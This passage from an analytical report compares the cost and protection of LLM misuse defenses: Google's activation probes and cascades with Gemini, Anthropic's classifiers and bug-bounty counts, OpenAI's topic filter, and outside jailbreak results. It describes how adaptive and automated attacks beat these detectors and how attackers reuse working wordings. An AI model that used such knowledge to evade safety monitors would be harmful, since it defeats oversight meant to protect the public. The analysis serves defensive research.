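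Kramár and colleagues selected a design that combines both methods. It computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest one. The telling token from the example has 94 percent of the weight within its stretch, however long the prompt is, and an isolated error usually has nine neighboring tokens that can offset it.

They also considered MultiMax, which has several sets of weights, each of which detects a different sign of harm. It adds up the highest token score from each set. Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and produced one similar to MultiMax without having been given MultiMax.

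| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, ten-token stretches | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
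| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The last column combines nine error rates and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Choosing a good starting point helped much less than choosing a good design.

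The attention probe did well once the researchers trained it on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive. Memory was much of the difficulty. If one layer produces 4,096 numbers per token and each takes two bytes, that layer's activations for a single million-token prompt fill about 8 gigabytes. The full set of long prompts did not fit in the fast memory of Google's processors, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. Their new designs were nearly as accurate after training on about 3,200 examples, all of them short prompts.

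Avoiding the 22-fold increase saves money during development because developers train probes many times. A search like AlphaEvolve's would be much harder to afford if every trial had to process million-token prompts. It doesn't reduce the computation a probe adds to each user's request, which was already tiny.

### Three different cost figures for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues give several figures for the savings, and each describes a different way of running the detector.

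The probe alone costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash check every prompt. Parts of the paper describe probes as more accurate than language models, but in its main results the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 for Flash and 2.21 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the smaller Flash-Lite did worse than the probe, at 3.71.

The cascade uses Flash only for cases that the probe leaves uncertain. It had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost.

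Kramár and colleagues say in one place that the cascade with the lowest error sends 8 percent of prompts to Flash, and in another that it sends about 3 percent. Neither share matches the figure of one fiftieth of the cost, which would mean sending 2 percent if all prompts were equally long. The one-fiftieth figure may belong to a cheaper setting, or Flash may receive mostly short prompts. Some prompts in the test had 900,000 tokens, so a small share of the tokens could be a much larger share of the prompts.

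A cascade can be more accurate than its expensive component alone because its two components make different mistakes, as in Anthropic's system. Google's Flash model missed 8.7 percent of attacks that used publicly known jailbreak methods, while the selected probe missed 2.4 percent. On attacks spread over several turns, Flash missed 13.5 percent and the probe missed 26.3 percent.

To find the best thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with Flash checking every prompt. They then let the probe replace Flash on more and more prompts, starting with those the probe scores highest and lowest and working inward. At each step, they move inward from whichever end adds the least error per Flash call saved. The error can fall at first, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

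For some cost limits, the best policy chooses at random between two pairs of thresholds. The researchers point out that an attacker could exploit this by resending a prompt until it gets through. The setting with the lowest error needs no randomness.

The cascade's accuracy advantage over Flash is less certain than its cost saving. The error bars overlap for most settings, and the researchers used the test results to pick the best points. A cautious reading is that the cascade is about as accurate as Flash at a small fraction of the cost.

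Google's probes also cover less than Anthropic's. They read only the prompt, so they can't catch harm that appears only in the answer, and they use a single layer from the middle of the model. Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that read every layer, and they suggest that the two companies' methods could be combined.

### OpenAI's filter by topic

The first of OpenAI's two tiers, which selects content for Safety Reasoner to check, has an easier task. The GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes it as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology.

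A topic filter doesn't have to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker, so a small model is enough, and developers can train it without a large collection of jailbreaks. Anthropic's first stage has the harder task of recognizing signs of a jailbreak, but it can let most ordinary biology questions through without a second check.

The amount of computation OpenAI's design adds therefore depends on what customers ask about. Suppose the second check needs as much computation as answering the request. If 0.5 percent of a general service's requests concern biology, the check would add 0.5 percent to its computation, but on a service for biology laboratories it would nearly double the total.

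If an attacker hides the subject of a request, the topic filter may never pass it to the second tier. Checking the answer as well as the prompt makes this evasion harder, because a useful answer about a pathogen usually has to mention biology.

### Who can use a probe

Customers who rent a model through an API and companies that sell guards for other companies' models can't run a probe, because they receive only the model's text, not its activations. However efficient probes become, they have to pay for a separate model to read everything. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can access the activations, although it may need to change its serving software.

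A small company with an open model could follow much of Google's method. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, using public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news. The ordinary attention probe did as well as the new designs there because the training and test texts were of the same kind. The new designs are worth using mainly when real prompts differ from the training data, such as by being much longer.

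A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. The same position in the list of activations can represent something different in the next model, so the developer has to train a new probe for every release. Training is quick. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to store and reload them, and they could train several probes at once on the same activations.

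Producing the training examples takes more work. Sharma and colleagues generated theirs with a version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse, which outsiders can't get. For the 2026 experiments, Cunningham and colleagues labeled the exchanges with a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 and trained the probe on those labels. They report that labels from their original data pipeline worked about as well, so a large classifier isn't necessary, but somebody still has to build the pipeline and check that its examples are good.

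The software around the classifier also needs testing. While outsiders were trying to break the prototype, an error in Anthropic's system let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the text. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced the result to this error, which a better classifier would not have fixed.

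## Whether weak protection is the real obstacle

Even a detector that adds only 1 percent to a service's computation is wasteful if jailbreaks get past it. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that they defeated all 12 defenses it tested, most of them in more than 90 percent of attempts. The research team included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so those companies almost certainly know about the result.

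The researchers gave the attacks large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much effort that took. A developer also needs to know the effort, because a defense that takes specialists months to break may be worth running, unlike one that fails against the first rephrased prompt.

### Cases that separate weakness from price

SmoothLLM with ten copies takes a lot of computation and also lets many fluent attacks through, so either fault could explain its absence from commercial services. Defenses with only one of these faults are better evidence of which one keeps defenses from shipping.

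| Defense | Added computation | Protection | Public record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 900% | PAIR still succeeds 25 to 47% of the time | None |
| Perplexity filter | About 0.1% | Little against readable attacks | None |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | Jailbreak success falls from 86 to 4.4% | Deployed with Claude Opus 4 |
| Google's probes | Almost none | Good against known attacks, poor against adaptive ones | Deployed in Gemini |

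Perplexity filters and safety reminders need so little computation that computing expense can't explain why any service lacks them. False refusals might explain the absence of reminders, which made GPT-4 Turbo refuse more harmless prompts in tests by Mai and colleagues. The perplexity filter in those tests caused no extra refusals but also stopped none of the attacks, so its lack of benefit is the only reason for an operator to leave it out.

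Other evidence on defenses that add little or no computation is similar. *The Attacker Moves Second* found no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that succeeded with and without prompt-based defenses. Circuit breaking, which adds no computation per request, failed in every test against the strongest attack.

None of this proves that operators leave these methods out, since a company could keep a reminder in a model's hidden instructions without mentioning it.

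Anthropic's 2025 classifiers are evidence that weak protection is not the real obstacle. Anthropic's reported results imply that the classifiers blocked about 95 percent of the attacks that would have got past the model's own training. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 report on tests of deployed defenses, says that people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the system and that only one attack had fully succeeded. Yet Cunningham and colleagues say that computation and refusals limited its use. A defense can therefore protect well by the standards of its time and still be hard to deploy, although these drawbacks didn't prevent all use of this one. A company may also accept greater drawbacks in a defense it invented than in an outsider's.

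Google put probes into Gemini even though Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. That weakness evidently didn't rule out a defense that needs almost no computation. It might have ruled out one that raised computing costs by a fifth, but we can't tell from the Gemini case.

The perplexity filter and the probe both take little compute, and determined attackers can beat both. Against other attackers, the probe does much better. Google's selected probe caught about 91 percent of plainly worded attacks and 98 percent of those that used publicly known jailbreaks, while the filter mostly catches gibberish. Developers may be willing to accept a defense that skilled attackers can beat, as long as it stops ordinary ones. Two examples are thin support for a general rule, but this explanation fits both, while the idea that developers reject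 any defense that adaptive attacks can beat does not.

### Whether the savings weakened protection

Anthropic's final system uses 3.5 percent as much computation as the older pair of classifiers. For each version, the company paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and counted what it calls high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as one if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

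The table shows the counts from Cunningham and colleagues, with rough 95 percent intervals that treat each discovery as a rare, independent event.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
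| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery, and its interval overlaps most of the first system's. If the two systems were equally easy to break, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in the final system's 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. The intervals would not overlap if testers had sent about 560,000 queries and still found only one vulnerability. The intervals are probably too narrow, because one skilled tester may account for several discoveries.

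The first system is also the wrong baseline for the savings, because Anthropic first increased the computation by moving to the exchange classifier and then reduced it. Testers found two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier and one in the final system. With so few, a 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.01 to 11, so the final system could be far harder to break than the exchange classifier or several times easier.

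Anthropic also changed the rules between those two tests. Before testing the cascade, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with scoring guides, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Smaller rewards for partial success may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions, but the scoring guides probably made testers more effective, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

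The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the first switch mattered much, because earlier work found that the classifier largely determines how well the whole system resists attack.

The fairest comparison is between the last two systems, which Anthropic tested under the revised rules, and it also covers the step that cut computation eightfold. At the cascade's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could easily be chance. The test showed no sign that the probe weakened protection, but it was too small to show that the probe helped. The 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts are a larger sample, and the probe and classifier together did better on them than the classifier alone, although recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defense.

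Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the one successful attack on the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery against any other version. This measure favors systems with fewer known vulnerabilities, because the quickest of 13 discoveries is likely to be quicker than a single one.

A bounty program also measures only what its participants can do. No participant found a jailbreak that got past the cascade and drew out answers to all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

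Google's figures come from a larger test. Kramár and colleagues used automated red teaming, in which a language model generated disguised versions of cyberattack requests, and counted how many each detector missed. The selected probe missed 42.46 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20.65 percent. These percentages are consistent with a set of 431 attacks, of which the probe missed 183 and Flash 89. Chance can't explain a difference that large in a set of that size.

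The probe's low price doesn't explain it either, as the results for other detectors show.

| Detector | Automated attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Selected probe with MultiMax scoring | 22.97% | 12.75% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 27.61% | 5.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.87% | 6.71% |
| Selected probe | 42.46% | 6.71% |

A different rule for combining its scores brought the selected probe close to Flash at practically the same tiny cost, but the probe then flagged nearly twice as many harmless questions. AlphaEvolve's probe beat the much more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro on both measures, though it missed more of the publicly known jailbreaks than the selected probe did. An attacker who kept trying might succeed more often than these rates suggest, because the language model wrote each disguised request in a single attempt.

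Making a detector stricter stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. A developer who rejected a detector could therefore truthfully say either that it didn't stop the attacks or that it refused too many harmless requests, since both complaints may describe the same detector at different thresholds.

### What outsiders found in 2026

UK AISI reported in February that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against two of the strongest deployed defenses, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The testers also used accounts that were exempt from bans, which an ordinary attacker would not have. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures.

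In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the strongest known attack evaded the company's latest deployed classifier on 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology prompts. They also found that the attack did little to reduce the model's abilities.

Researchers broke defenses against misuse in cybersecurity much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with what the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the company's strongest safeguards. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated them, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The months and hours aren't directly comparable, since researchers spent the months inventing a general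 method and the hours developing one jailbreak. The difference is still consistent with Davies's finding that biological safeguards take longer to break than others.

The same thing seems to have happened with the next model. Penligent, a security vendor, says OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of UK AISI's testing before launch, some developed within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks reported to it. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol that July. The fixes may explain the difference, or UK AISI's testers may have had more skill or better access.

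These tests support the claim that current defenses fail against the best attackers. But both companies kept their defenses running and repaired them, which suggests that such failures don't keep defenses out of services.

A much smaller weakness led Anthropic to take two of its models offline. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic called the bypass "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it revealed only minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing it that way, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report and says Anthropic did not pay her, also regarded the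 requests as ordinary defensive work.

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests in question, but the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic thus accepted more false refusals to close a gap that, by its own account, barely mattered. A developer that expects regulators to react like this has a reason to run stricter defenses than its own estimate of the harm would justify.

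### The case for a defense that experts can beat

Few attackers have months to spend on a jailbreak. UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people, who may send fewer queries and have trouble carrying out complicated attacks. A defense that takes an expert weeks to break may be enough to stop them. *The Attacker Moves Second* is critical of defenses but also acknowledges that detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

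A detector is even more useful if the provider keeps a record of its flags. Suppose someone needs ten separate answers to complete a harmful project, and the detector misses 42 percent of such requests. If the misses were independent, the chance of getting all ten answers without a flag would be about one in 5,900. In practice they aren't, because an attacker who finds a wording that works will reuse it. Flags are therefore most informative while the attacker is still searching for that wording.

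Account bans exploit that search, which needed hundreds of thousands of queries in UK AISI's attack. Suppose an attack takes 600,000 queries, the classifier flags a third of them, and the provider closes any account after 50 flags. The attacker would use up 4,000 accounts. But a biologist who gets a false refusal every other day would also reach 50 flags in 100 days, so the provider has to examine what the flags have in common before closing an account.

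UK AISI recommends monitoring across many requests because it expects that better classifiers alone will struggle to stop its attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly found that stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem. One well-made prompt can get past every detector that judges a single exchange, but monitoring can still pick up the thousands of failed attempts that came before it.

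The main objection to an imperfect defense is that a developer may trust it too much and release a more dangerous model. Suppose a successful attack on the new model would do ten times as much harm as one on the old, undefended model. The developer believes its defense stops 95 percent of attacks, but it stops only 80 percent when attackers adapt to it. The developer expects the total harm to halve (10 × 0.05 = 0.5), but it doubles (10 × 0.2 = 2).

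*The Attacker Moves Second* warns that good results on old, fixed attacks give a false sense of security. Developers can help somewhat by being candid about weaknesses. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic maintains that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. A developer that accepts this would want to know how long skilled attackers need to break its safeguards, and what else would stop them, before it releases a more dangerous model.

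The objection is much weaker when the developer would have released the same model anyway. In that case, the defense can't lead the developer to make a riskier release, and even a defense that stops only careless attackers reduces the harm.
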